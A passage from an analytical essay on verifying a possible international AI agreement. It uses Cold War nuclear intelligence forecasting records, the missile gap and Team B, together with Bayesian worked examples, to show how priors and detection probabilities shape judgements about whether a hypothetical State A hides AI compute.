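| They expected it to, and it did not | 18 | 8 |
| They expected it not to, and it did not | 7 | 92 |
| They expected it not to, and it did | 4 | 13 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Analysts failed to foresee 22% of the real efforts in the 1950s (4 of 18) and 23% in the 1960s (13 of 56), but the share of other cases in which they raised a false alarm fell from 72% to 8%.

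The same counts give a rough likelihood ratio for an analyst's verdict. In 1957–58 analysts were almost as likely to predict a bomb effort when there was none (72%) as when there was one (78%), a ratio of 1.1. Such a prediction should have raised a 10% prior only to about 11%. In the 1960s the ratio was 9.6, enough to raise the same prior to 52%. A verdict that a country did not want the bomb would have lowered the 10% to 8% in the first period and to 2.7% in the second. These ratios are approximate, because the estimates covered the same countries repeatedly and the analysts' verdicts already reflected their own priors.

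Miller also checked calibration, meaning whether events that analysts rated at, say, 75% happened about 75% of the time. In 1957–58, only 35% of the events rated at 75% happened, and six of the 14 forecasts presented as certain came true. In the 1960s, 76% of the events rated at 75% happened, and 29 of the 31 forecasts presented as certain came true. Even then, three of the 35 events that analysts ruled out entirely happened. If an analyst puts the chance of a hidden program in State A at zero, a verifier should treat that as at least a few percent.

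A common way to combine these measures is the Brier score, the average of:

(forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the countries that the intelligence agencies had made priority targets in 1958, analysts scored 0.52 over the two years covered in the 1950s. That was worse than the 0.24 they would have scored by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of those events that actually happened (the base rate). Over the next seven years, in the 1960s, the analysts scored 0.065, far better than the base rate's 0.23. The comparison somewhat favors the base rate, since nobody in 1957 could have known it.

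### Why the forecasts improved

Miller concludes that accuracy rose because the agencies learned from their early failures, and the appendix tests several other explanations. President Kennedy cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had risen before he took office. The first American spy satellites, Corona, began flying in 1959, but they did not concentrate on Japan and the friendly European states, where forecasts improved most. Vaguer forecasts do not explain the improvement either. About a fifth of analysts' statements used words like "could" or "might" and were too vague to score, and that share was slightly higher in the 1950s.

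Staff turnover is harder to rule out as a reason for the jump in accuracy in 1960. The board that supervised the estimates lost five of its thirteen members between 1957 and 1958 and then no more through 1960, but the records don't cover the junior analysts who wrote the drafts.

Analysts sometimes predicted a country's choice correctly but misjudged the reasons for it. In the 1960s they correctly expected West Germany not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they probably gave too much weight to its treaty commitments and at first overlooked American opposition. They also overestimated the Japanese public's hostility to nuclear weapons. An analyst who is right for the wrong reason may be wrong when circumstances change.

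Accuracy varied by country, though few countries have enough forecasts to compare. Analysts were right in 87% of 15 forecasts about China, 83% of 18 about India, and 80% for both West Germany and Japan, with 20 forecasts each. They were right in 67% of 12 forecasts about Canada and one of three about South Africa. Miller found no clear difference in overall accuracy between allies and adversaries once he allowed for other factors. That is mildly encouraging for a verifier judging a rival, but China was the only adversary on the list with a large nuclear weapons effort.

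The 11 estimates about Israel scored 82%, but a high average can include a very large error. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, American officials discovered Israel's secret reactor at Dimona only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear program. In a January 1961 inquiry into the failure, the intelligence agencies called for more reporting on the political reasons a country might want the bomb.

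None of these countries was breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty did not yet exist. Governments that have promised not to build nuclear weapons have more reason to hide that they want them. Miller checked whether forecasts became less accurate after the treaty by scoring an estimate from 1974, and found that 89% of its forecasts were correct. One document can't settle the question, but this one gives no sign of a large decline in accuracy.

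### Did analysts exaggerate or underestimate?

Other studies of intelligence on nuclear weapons seem to contradict one another. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist then at Harvard, compared American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the West and East German ones were right about half the time. When agencies misjudged a country's progress, they usually underestimated it. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

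Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite view in a 2014 article on American misestimates of nuclear programs. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same question, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a bomb and found that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch reported in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about Montgomery's research, that Washington had overestimated the capabilities of nine of the 16 countries. A third group of scholars found that American agencies predicted more nuclear states than ever appeared.

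Much of the disagreement goes away once these are treated as answers to different questions. The first is whether a country will seek the bomb, which is about intent. The second is how soon it could finish one, which is about progress and arises mainly for countries already trying. The third is how many nuclear states there will be, which depends on the answers to the first two, added up over every country with a reactor.

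An agency can easily overestimate how many countries will build a bomb while underestimating how fast a given country will progress. Suppose analysts give each of 20 capable countries a 25% chance of building a bomb within ten years, and only two do. The analysts expected five new nuclear states, so they overestimated the spread. If they also expected those two countries to need eight years, and both needed five, they underestimated progress. The first mistake comes from treating ability as a sign of intent, and the second from secrecy, which hides work from analysts.

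Experts have a mixed record of judging weapons programs. The National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, lists France, China, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel as the countries that analysts of the late 1950s thought had the greatest potential to develop nuclear weapons. Only France, China and Israel did so. At the end of the Second World War, American agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and the head of the American bomb project predicted it would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* reports that American agencies foresaw the general course of North Korea's program but not its rapid progress in 2017.

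By Miller's count, analysts in 1957–58 predicted a bomb effort in 32 assessments when 18 would have been right. In 1960–66 they made that prediction in 51 assessments when 56 would have been right. Analysts had stopped exaggerating by 1960, at least about intent.

That doesn't explain why Bollfrass and Montgomery disagree, because both studied progress. Part of the disagreement may come from whether they counted estimates or countries. In an invented archive of 1,000 estimates on 16 countries, suppose 901 estimates are right, 90 are too low and nine are too high. Underestimates are then ten times as common as overestimates. But if the nine high estimates concern nine different countries, a scholar who labels each country by its most notorious error could count nine of the 16 as overestimated. Bollfrass and Montgomery may also have scored worst-case dates differently. An estimate that a country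 could have a bomb "by 1970 at the earliest" looks like an exaggeration if the country never builds one, but the analyst may have meant only that 1970 was possible.

The answer accepted as correct can also change. Koch wrote in 2010 that Montgomery considered American warnings of a North Korean uranium enrichment program dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. Montgomery may still be right in his broader complaint that American estimates of North Korea tracked American policy. A government that wants a confrontation may get more alarming estimates even when the danger is real.

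### Judging intent and judging capability

Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* takes the closest look at how judgements of capability and intent differ. It compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. India eventually built a nuclear arsenal, while Argentina did not and probably never meant to. Analysts usually described current capabilities accurately. They admitted ignorance far more often about intent, and collecting more information about it did not reliably help.

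India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, surprised all three governments, although its facilities were mostly in plain view. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but conceded that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret. American analysts came closer in 1972, when they put the chance of a test within several years at roughly even and expected India to call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to the question, and an official inquiry found that each intelligence collector had assumed another was mainly responsible for finding out what India intended.

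Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978, and only about a dozen Argentines knew of the whole project. British assessments from 1979 and 1980 correctly concluded that Argentina had no weapons program, but they did not mention the plant. American assessments did not mention it either before Argentina announced it in 1983. A former Argentine official claimed that an American attaché had asked to see the site after satellites photographed it, and that his hosts camouflaged everything and he left having learned nothing.

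A verifier could make either error with State A. It might know of every large data center in the country and still misread its leaders' intentions, as happened with India. Or it might correctly judge that the leaders did not want to break the agreement, but miss 50,000 chips they had set aside for another purpose.

Bollfrass found that, in the Indian case, analysts who believed a country had a nuclear rival were more inclined to overestimate its program. A verifier who suspects State A mainly because it fears a competitor may make the same mistake. His wider comparison found that assessments were less accurate for large, complex programs and for those that relied on imports. State A's AI industry would probably fit both descriptions. But inspections of civilian plants improved the intelligence agencies' own estimates, and the restrictions a government refused to accept gave useful clues to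 the options it wanted to keep.

### Quick judgements by 2,000 officials

Teams write National Intelligence Estimates over weeks or months, but ministers and generals often act on first impressions. Friedman (2025) measured the accuracy of such impressions in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries who were attending four defence colleges and intelligence schools. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs was true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so Friedman could score the estimates immediately.

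The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated at 90% were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Statements they rated higher were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that advantage. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Of the officials whose answers Friedman scored, 96% would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

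They also leaned towards believing whichever statement they were shown. Friedman gave half of a group a statement such as "Boko Haram has killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010" and the other half its reverse. The two halves' average probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was 110% on average and above 100% for 244 of 280 pairs.

Experts could make the same mistake about State A. An organiser could ask half of them for the chance that it has a hidden cluster and the other half for the chance that it has none. If the average answers were 30% and 80%, they would add up to 110%. Dividing 30 by 110 gives about 27%, so the wording of the question alone would have added about three points to the prior.

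Brief training helped a little. Friedman gave a random subset of the officials an explanation, about two minutes long, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. Training this short is worth doing, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

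Friedman advises officials to treat a likely claim as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. Moving towards 50% when in doubt makes sense for his pairs of statements, because exactly one statement in each pair is true. It would be bad advice for State A, because hidden programs are much rarer than that. An expert who suspects overconfidence should instead move towards the treaty record, which gave 12.3% with equal weights. For example, moving halfway there changes a judgement of 60% to 36%, and one of 2% to about 7%.

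The survey measured quick intuition in people with little at stake, so it does not refute Miller's more favourable results for formal estimates. Friedman cites research by David Mandel and Alan Barnes on 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. A study of 99 American forecasts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Published results differ on whether analysts' confidence should be adjusted up or down, so a verifier would do best to score its own analysts' forecasts.

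### Private estimates, then discussion

Researchers have developed procedures for improving group estimates. One is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert studies the question and privately writes down an estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's estimates without names, discuss the differences, and privately revise their own. The organiser averages the final figures. Writing the first estimate alone keeps a senior or talkative member from swaying the others, and the experts don't have to reach agreement.

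Discussion is most useful for finding misunderstandings. Suppose five experts first put the chance of a hidden cluster in State A at 3%, 8%, 10%, 25% and 60%, an average of 21%. In discussion, they find that the last expert was counting clusters of 1,000 chips, while the others meant 50,000. The last expert would say 20% for 50,000 chips, so the average falls to 13%, although no one has learned anything about State A.

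*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop that used the method. The organisers asked whether a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States built one by 2035. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy met online for three hours. They had some training in calibration, made private estimates, and then saw each other's figures under pseudonyms.

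Next the organisers showed them data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes. The share that came from government-led projects varied widely between classes.

| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Very expensive projects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
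| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

An interactive tool let participants weight the classes themselves. With equal weights, it gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants said the data had led them to raise their estimates, but the group's final average was only 34%, so they treated the history as one consideration among several. Their reasons for going lower included that the government moves slowly and might prefer to leave the work to companies.

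The workshop changed few minds. Participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones, and their average uncertainty did not shrink. The policy specialists ended at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. Discussion did clear up one misunderstanding, as several people had not realized at first that a question about military control assumed a government project.

The participants' average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. If a panel on State A ended up with the same spread, a search that had a 90% chance of detecting a program but found nothing would leave the probability of one between 1.2% and 13.5%. That range is wide, but it would reflect the panel's uncertainty, and readers could see from the written reasons which inputs caused it.

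For State A, the organisers could present the treaty classes in the same way, after the panel members had made their first private estimates, so that everyone could see how the history changed those estimates. The organisers' choice of classes would have some influence on the result. Including export controls, for example, would raise the panel's estimates. It would be fairer to let people with opposing views nominate classes, and to ask for separate estimates of motive, capability, opportunity and decision.

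### Weighting experts by their results

A plain average gives the best and worst judges on the panel equal influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a remedy in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The organiser mixes in test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low figure and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.

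With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. Cooke's method compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s, through:

2 × (number of questions) × sum of s × ln(s/p)

A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. One whose ranges are much too narrow, so that the answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't score well by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

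If three experts give priors of 5%, 20% and 60% for State A, the plain average is 28%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 15%. The benefit of such weights is disputed. The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that their advantage over a plain average may largely disappear on questions other than those used to set the weights.

State A poses a further difficulty because good test questions are hard to find for some inputs. An organiser can easily test knowledge of capability and opportunity, for example by asking how many AI servers a country imported in a given year, or how long a known smuggling ring operated before investigators found it. But such questions are poor tests of who understands State A's leaders, and Bollfrass thinks that technical and political analysis require different skills. It would be safer to weight the experts separately for each of the four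 inputs, and to use nearly equal weights for motive and decision.

### Shared mistakes and missing answers

Averaging reduces the errors that experts make independently, but it can't remove the ones they share. If each of n experts has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If eleven experts are each typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 6 points when their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 15 points, and adding a thousand more experts would reduce that only to about 14.

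Analysts from different countries made the same mistake about India before its 1974 nuclear test. American, British and German analysts all assumed that India would not use plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor for an explosion, because that would break its promises to Canada. India had openly said that it saw no such conflict. British intelligence once noted that India might evade the safeguards on Canadian reactors, but removed the sentence before sharing the assessment with its closest intelligence partners, including Canada. A panel drawn from those governments would have agreed on the wrong answer. Organisers of a panel on State A could look for people with different training and sources, including some from governments that don't share intelligence with each other, though security rules will make this hard.

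Calibration training and performance weights also depend on finding out who was right. If State A has a hidden program, discovering it may take many years. If it has none, inspectors can never quite prove that, so an expert who said 40% and one who said 2% may both go on believing they were right.

Historians face a milder form of the same problem. Scholars still disagree, for example, about what Argentina intended. When Miller replaced one published list of states that had sought the bomb with another, the share of correct forecasts changed to 75%. A forecast of restraint also counts as correct if the state had a program that nobody has discovered. If five of the 92 forecasts of restraint from the 1960s that were counted as correct had missed such a program, the accuracy of those forecasts would drop from 88% to 83%.

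A verifier can score its experts on related questions that will be resolved within about a year, such as how many chips the next inspection will fail to locate, or whether State A will admit inspectors to a particular site. The second kind of question is a better test of how well experts judge motive, because the answer depends on a decision by State A's leaders. But an expert could predict dozens of these routine decisions correctly and still misjudge the one the leaders tried hardest to hide.

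## Why do different priors lead to opposite conclusions from the same search?

Suppose inspectors spend a year in State A and find no hidden cluster. One analyst considers the matter closed, while another is nearly as worried as before. They may have started from different priors, or they may disagree about how likely the inspectors were to find a cluster if one existed, or about whether a clean report is reassuring at all. The source of the disagreement matters because evidence that would resolve one of these disputes might not resolve another.

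### Different priors, same view of the search

A suspicious observer might think there is a 50% chance that State A has a hidden program, while a trusting one might think there is a 5% chance. Both think that each search has a 70% chance of finding the program if it exists, and that the searches fail independently.

| Searches that found nothing | Suspicious observer | Trusting observer | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of their odds |
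|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45 | 19 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 1.6% | 21.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.5% | 7.8 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 19 |

Every null search multiplies both observers' odds by 0.3, so the suspicious observer's odds stay 19 times the trusting observer's. Evidence against State A also leaves the odds 19 times apart. For example, a report that is three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't would raise the suspicious observer's original 50% to 75% and the trusting observer's original 5% to 13.6%.

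Whether the gap matters depends on the threshold governments set for action. If they had agreed to demand extra inspections above 5%, the two observers would disagree about whether to demand them after one search and after two, but not after three. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to tolerate, because enough good searches that find nothing bring both observers' estimates close to zero.

### Different views of the search

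Now suppose the suspicious observer thinks the search had only a 30% chance of finding a program if one existed, while the trusting observer thinks it had a 90% chance. After the search finds nothing, the suspicious observer puts the probability of a program at 41% and the trusting one puts it at 0.5%. The suspicious observer's odds were 19 times the trusting observer's before the search and are 133 times as high after it.

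| | If detection was 30% likely | If detection was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 50% | 41.2% | 9.1% |
| Prior of 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

If an engineer convinced the suspicious observer that the search was good, the observer's estimate would fall from 41% to 9%. If a historian instead persuaded the observer to adopt the lower prior, without changing their view of the search, the estimate would fall to 3.6%. The prior matters more here, but neither argument alone would bring the estimate down to 0.5%.

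People with high priors tend to doubt the search. Someone who thinks State A's leaders are ruthless and skilful will expect them both to cheat and to hide it well. A null result can also push observers' opinions of the search further apart. Suppose both observers think the search is equally likely to have been good (90% detection) or poor (20%). If it finds nothing, then under Bayes' rule the suspicious observer should lower the probability that it was good from 50% to 38%, because a poor search is more likely to miss a program. The trusting observer, who expected the search to find nothing anyway, should lower it only to 49%.

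In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) describe the same habit among economists. Those who already think an effect is small are more likely to blame the data or the method when a study finds a large one.

### When a clean record raises suspicion

Inspections often turn up small anomalies, such as a miscounted crate or an unexplained power reading. A state hiding a program may keep its records more carefully than an innocent one. Suppose inspectors find no anomalies 90% of the time in a state hiding a program and 70% of the time in an innocent state. Finding no anomalies then multiplies the odds of a program by 9/7, which raises a prior of 50% to 56% or a prior of 10% to 12.5%.

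This inference can be sound. Auditors distrust accounts that balance too neatly, and honest states have messy chip records. But the 90% and the 70% need evidence independent of the suspicion, such as how often inspectors find errors in countries that nobody suspects.

The inference also has a price. If hiding states have clean records 90% of the time, they show anomalies only 10% of the time, against 30% for innocent states. Finding an anomaly must therefore divide the odds by three and lower a prior of 50% to 25%. The observer expects a clean record with a probability of 80%, the average of 90% and 70%, and an anomaly with a probability of 20%:

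0.8 × 56.25% + 0.2 × 25% = 50%

Standard Bayesian reasoning requires an observer's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, to average out to the prior. *Rational Polarization*, a philosophy paper, describes this as a requirement that a person's current opinion match their estimate of their future rational opinion, though it argues that the standard assumptions are too strict. An observer who meets the requirement can't expect every possible search result to increase their suspicion.

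Someone who treats a clean record as skilful concealment and a miscounted crate as a sign of guilt breaks this rule. No inspection could lower that person's probability, so their belief rests entirely on the prior, though it might still be true.

Minor errors and direct signs of a program need separate treatment, though. An observer can consistently be reassured by a miscounted crate and alarmed by an unexplained plume of heat. Suppose the search also has a chance d of finding the cluster itself. The likelihood ratio for a spotless result is then:

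(1 − d) × 9/7

This is above 1 only if d is below 2/9, or about 22%, so a spotless result should raise suspicion only when the inspectors had little chance of finding the program. With d at 30%, a spotless result slightly lowers the odds, and with d at 90% it divides them by almost eight.

### How the same report can push two people apart

So far, both observers have moved in the same direction whenever they agreed about the evidence, but psychologists have often found that people move in opposite directions. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it was dangerous.

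*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, though many psychologists have called this irrational. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and the two people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. But if the evidence also depends on a third factor that they disagree about, their beliefs can move in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they disagree about who is the better player.

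For State A, the third factor could be who decides what the inspectors see. Both observers accept the four figures below, which give the chance of a clean record.

| | If State A has a program | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors choose the sites freely | 20% | 70% |
| State A steers them | 90% | 70% |

The suspicious observer thinks there is a 90% chance that State A steers the inspectors. A state with a program would then have a spotless record 83% of the time, compared with 70% for a state without one, so the record raises this observer's probability of a program from 50% to 54%. The trusting observer puts the chance of steering at 10%. A state with a program would then have a spotless record only 27% of the time, so the same record lowers this observer's probability from 5% to 2%.

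Another year of spotless records would push them further apart. They would do better to find out who picked the sites.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the experiments reasoned like this, only that the experiments can't rule it out. When they generated random versions of the situations in which rational divergence is possible, it occurred in about 5% to 12% of them. A verifier should therefore expect it sometimes, but not usually.

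### Will enough searches bring the observers together?

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of data will eventually make almost the same predictions. For this to happen, the two must agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Each may think the other's view very unlikely, but neither may assign zero probability to something the other considers possible.

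QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this kind of convergence with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One of two people initially expects heads 11% of the time, and the other expects 89%. After 600 flips, their expectations are about one percentage point apart.

Someone who can predict the next inspection of State A may still not know whether it has a program, whereas anyone who can predict a coin's flips knows its bias. Suppose both observers think State A may have found a way to hide a program that defeats the inspectors' methods completely. If there is a program, the suspicious observer thinks there is a 60% chance it is hidden this way, and the trusting observer thinks there is a 2% chance. If it is not hidden this way, each search has an independent 50% chance of finding it.

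| Null searches | Suspicious: a program exists | Trusting: a program exists | Suspicious: next search finds nothing | Trusting: next search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 90% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 2.6% | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 0.1% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

After ten searches, they agree almost perfectly about what the eleventh will find and still disagree about whether there is a program. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds, since it concerns predictions. If p is the prior and e is the chance that a program would be completely hidden from these methods, the posterior can never fall below:

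pe / (pe + 1 − p)

For the suspicious observer, this floor is 37.5%. More searches of the same type won't lower it, but a different method that works despite the concealment would.

In the usual model, observers know exactly how often each signal appears if a claim is true and how often if it is false. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any version of this model, arbitrarily small doubts about those frequencies can leave both observers nearly certain that their final beliefs will be far apart, even though each remains almost certain of eventually learning the truth. This happens because each expects the other to misread the evidence. In a two-state example that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) takes from this work, the observers' final beliefs differ whatever signals they see.

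Tiny doubts don't always have this effect. In the paper's main example, the observers still end up agreeing if they consider large errors in the assumed frequencies extremely unlikely, as they would be under a normal distribution, but may not if they consider such errors merely rare. They may also agree closely for a long time before their conclusions diverge. At first they know only roughly how often anomalies occur, and they interpret that in much the same way. Once they know the rate precisely, they may disagree about what it means.

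In one of the paper's examples, inspectors look for a covert nuclear program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a program, and residue at three sites would probably be conclusive. But if they found residue everywhere in the country, it would be sensible to start suspecting the instruments or the local geology. If a new test for hidden AI training flagged every office building in State A, inspectors would face the same problem.

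### Why shared priors matter

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann studied disagreement between people who have the same prior but different private information. QuantEcon contrasts this with the work of Blackwell and Dubins, who studied people with different priors and the same information. According to *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012), Aumann showed that Bayesian reasoners who observe each other's probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". The theorem requires the shared prior, and each person's probability must be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

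Two allied agencies might both start with a 10% prior that State A has a clandestine training program. One has an informant whose story is three times as likely if there is a program, which raises its estimate to 25%. The other has electricity records that are four times as likely if there is none, which lowers its estimate to 2.7%. If they tell each other these estimates, each can use the shared prior to work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both agencies then arrive at 7.7% without revealing their sources.

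If the agencies compare everything they know and still disagree, they must have different priors, or at least one of them doesn't believe the other. Rival governments will often doubt each other, because a government that gains from sounding alarmed or calm may state a probability it doesn't hold. Its rival can then learn little from the number.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, American intelligence services argued over how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union was deploying. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Garthoff traces the dispute through declassified estimates.

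Until March 1957 the agencies estimated that the first Soviet ICBMs would become operational in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Within weeks the agencies moved that date up to as early as 1958 and began to forecast a rapid build-up.

| Date of forecast | Source | Upper forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
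| December 1957 | All agencies jointly | 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | All agencies jointly | 700 by mid-1963 | About 200 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | All agencies jointly | 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |

The Air Force was the most alarmed, followed closely by the State Department and the Joint Staff. The CIA took what Garthoff calls a high middle position, and the Army and Navy gave much lower figures. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so if they saw no launchers, that could mean that few existed or that the planes hadn't flown over them.

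In 1958 and 1959, the Soviet Union paused its ICBM tests for a long time. The CIA, Army and Navy took the pause as a sign that the missile had problems. The Air Force argued that the tests had stopped because the missile worked, and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it in large numbers. Suppose two services both began with a 50% estimate of the chance of rapid deployment. If one thought a pause was twice as likely with rapid deployment as without it, and the other thought it was half as likely, the pause would move their estimates to 67% and 33%.

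Some of the high figures may have been higher than analysts actually believed. Analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. That difference can justify buying more weapons, but it doesn't make a large Soviet force more likely.

Satellite photographs ended the argument during 1961. They showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its bulky first ICBMs and was waiting for a better model. In September the agencies cut their estimate sharply. The services had different priors and had disagreed about the test pause, but they all accepted that the satellites would have photographed a large force if one had existed.

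The photographs settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders intended. In 1960 the Air Force had formally dissented from the view that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter an attack, insisting that they wanted decisive superiority. According to Garthoff, that dissent reappeared in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years.

The suspicious side was wrong about the missile gap, but it was not always wrong. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and they had 1,371. In his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Wohlstetter checked 51 American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers and concluded that the United States had systematically underestimated them for much longer than the missile gap lasted. He writes that even during the gap, underestimates of the Soviet medium-range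 missiles that threatened Europe roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs.

Wohlstetter also points out that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did what he could to persuade Americans that he had a large missile force. State A's leaders would have the opposite incentive. Satellites could expose Khrushchev's bluff by photographing places where missiles should have been. A verifier in State A would have to rule out a cluster built to look like something else.

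### Team B

In the mid-1970s several hard-line members of a board that advised the president on intelligence complained that the official estimates were complacent about the Soviet Union. They proposed giving the secret data behind those estimates to a group of outside sceptics. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The outsiders, known as Team B, reported that December.

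Team B also examined Soviet anti-submarine warfare. Navies mostly find submarines by sound. A system that didn't depend on sound might have let the Soviet Union find American missile submarines, the hardest part of the nuclear force to attack. American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a system. According to Garthoff, Team B regarded this as ominous rather than reassuring. In its report, Team B found it hard to explain why no system had appeared by then, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one unseen.

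Part of that reasoning is right. Suppose the prior for a secret system was 20%, and American intelligence had only a 10% chance of noticing one. Seeing nothing then lowers the probability only to 18.4%, so the lack of evidence was compatible with a hidden system. But it could not count in favour of one, because a null result was certain if there was no system and could not be more likely if there was one. For the lack of evidence to support a hidden system, as in the example of the spotless records, Team B would have had to show that a country without the system would normally produce some sign that was missing here, such as traces of failed experiments.

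Team B treated missing evidence differently elsewhere in the report. On whether Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, it said there was "no evidence either in their theoretical writings or in their actions", and it took that lack of evidence as a reason to think they did not. In both cases Team B reached the more alarming conclusion.

Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led Team B, later defended it by arguing that CIA analysts had projected American ideas about nuclear war onto Soviet leaders, an assumption the team was meant to test. The defence has some merit. Even Garthoff, one of Team B's harshest critics, agrees that the agencies had misunderstood Soviet priorities and had underestimated the growth of the missile force in the 1960s, partly because they assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a modest deterrent.

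That record justified a fresh look and perhaps a higher prior for Soviet ambitions, but it did not make the lack of evidence for a particular system a sign that the system existed. Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. For example, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The anti-submarine threat never appeared either. Garthoff is hardly a neutral judge, since he had spent years on the estimates and arms talks that Team B's allies were attacking, but these comparisons don't depend on his opinions.

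### "China would cheat"

The same disagreements arise over an AI agreement. In a post, MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the strictest of the proposed treaties, responds to people who say China "always breaks its word on international agreements" and would start a covert project that nobody could catch.

The objection combines a high prior with a low detection probability. Suppose a critic puts the chance that China would run a hidden program at 80% and the chance that inspectors would find such a program at 20%, while a supporter puts them at 10% and 90%. These figures are invented, and neither side has published any. If a search finds nothing, the critic's probability that a hidden program exists falls to 76% and the supporter's falls to 1.1%.

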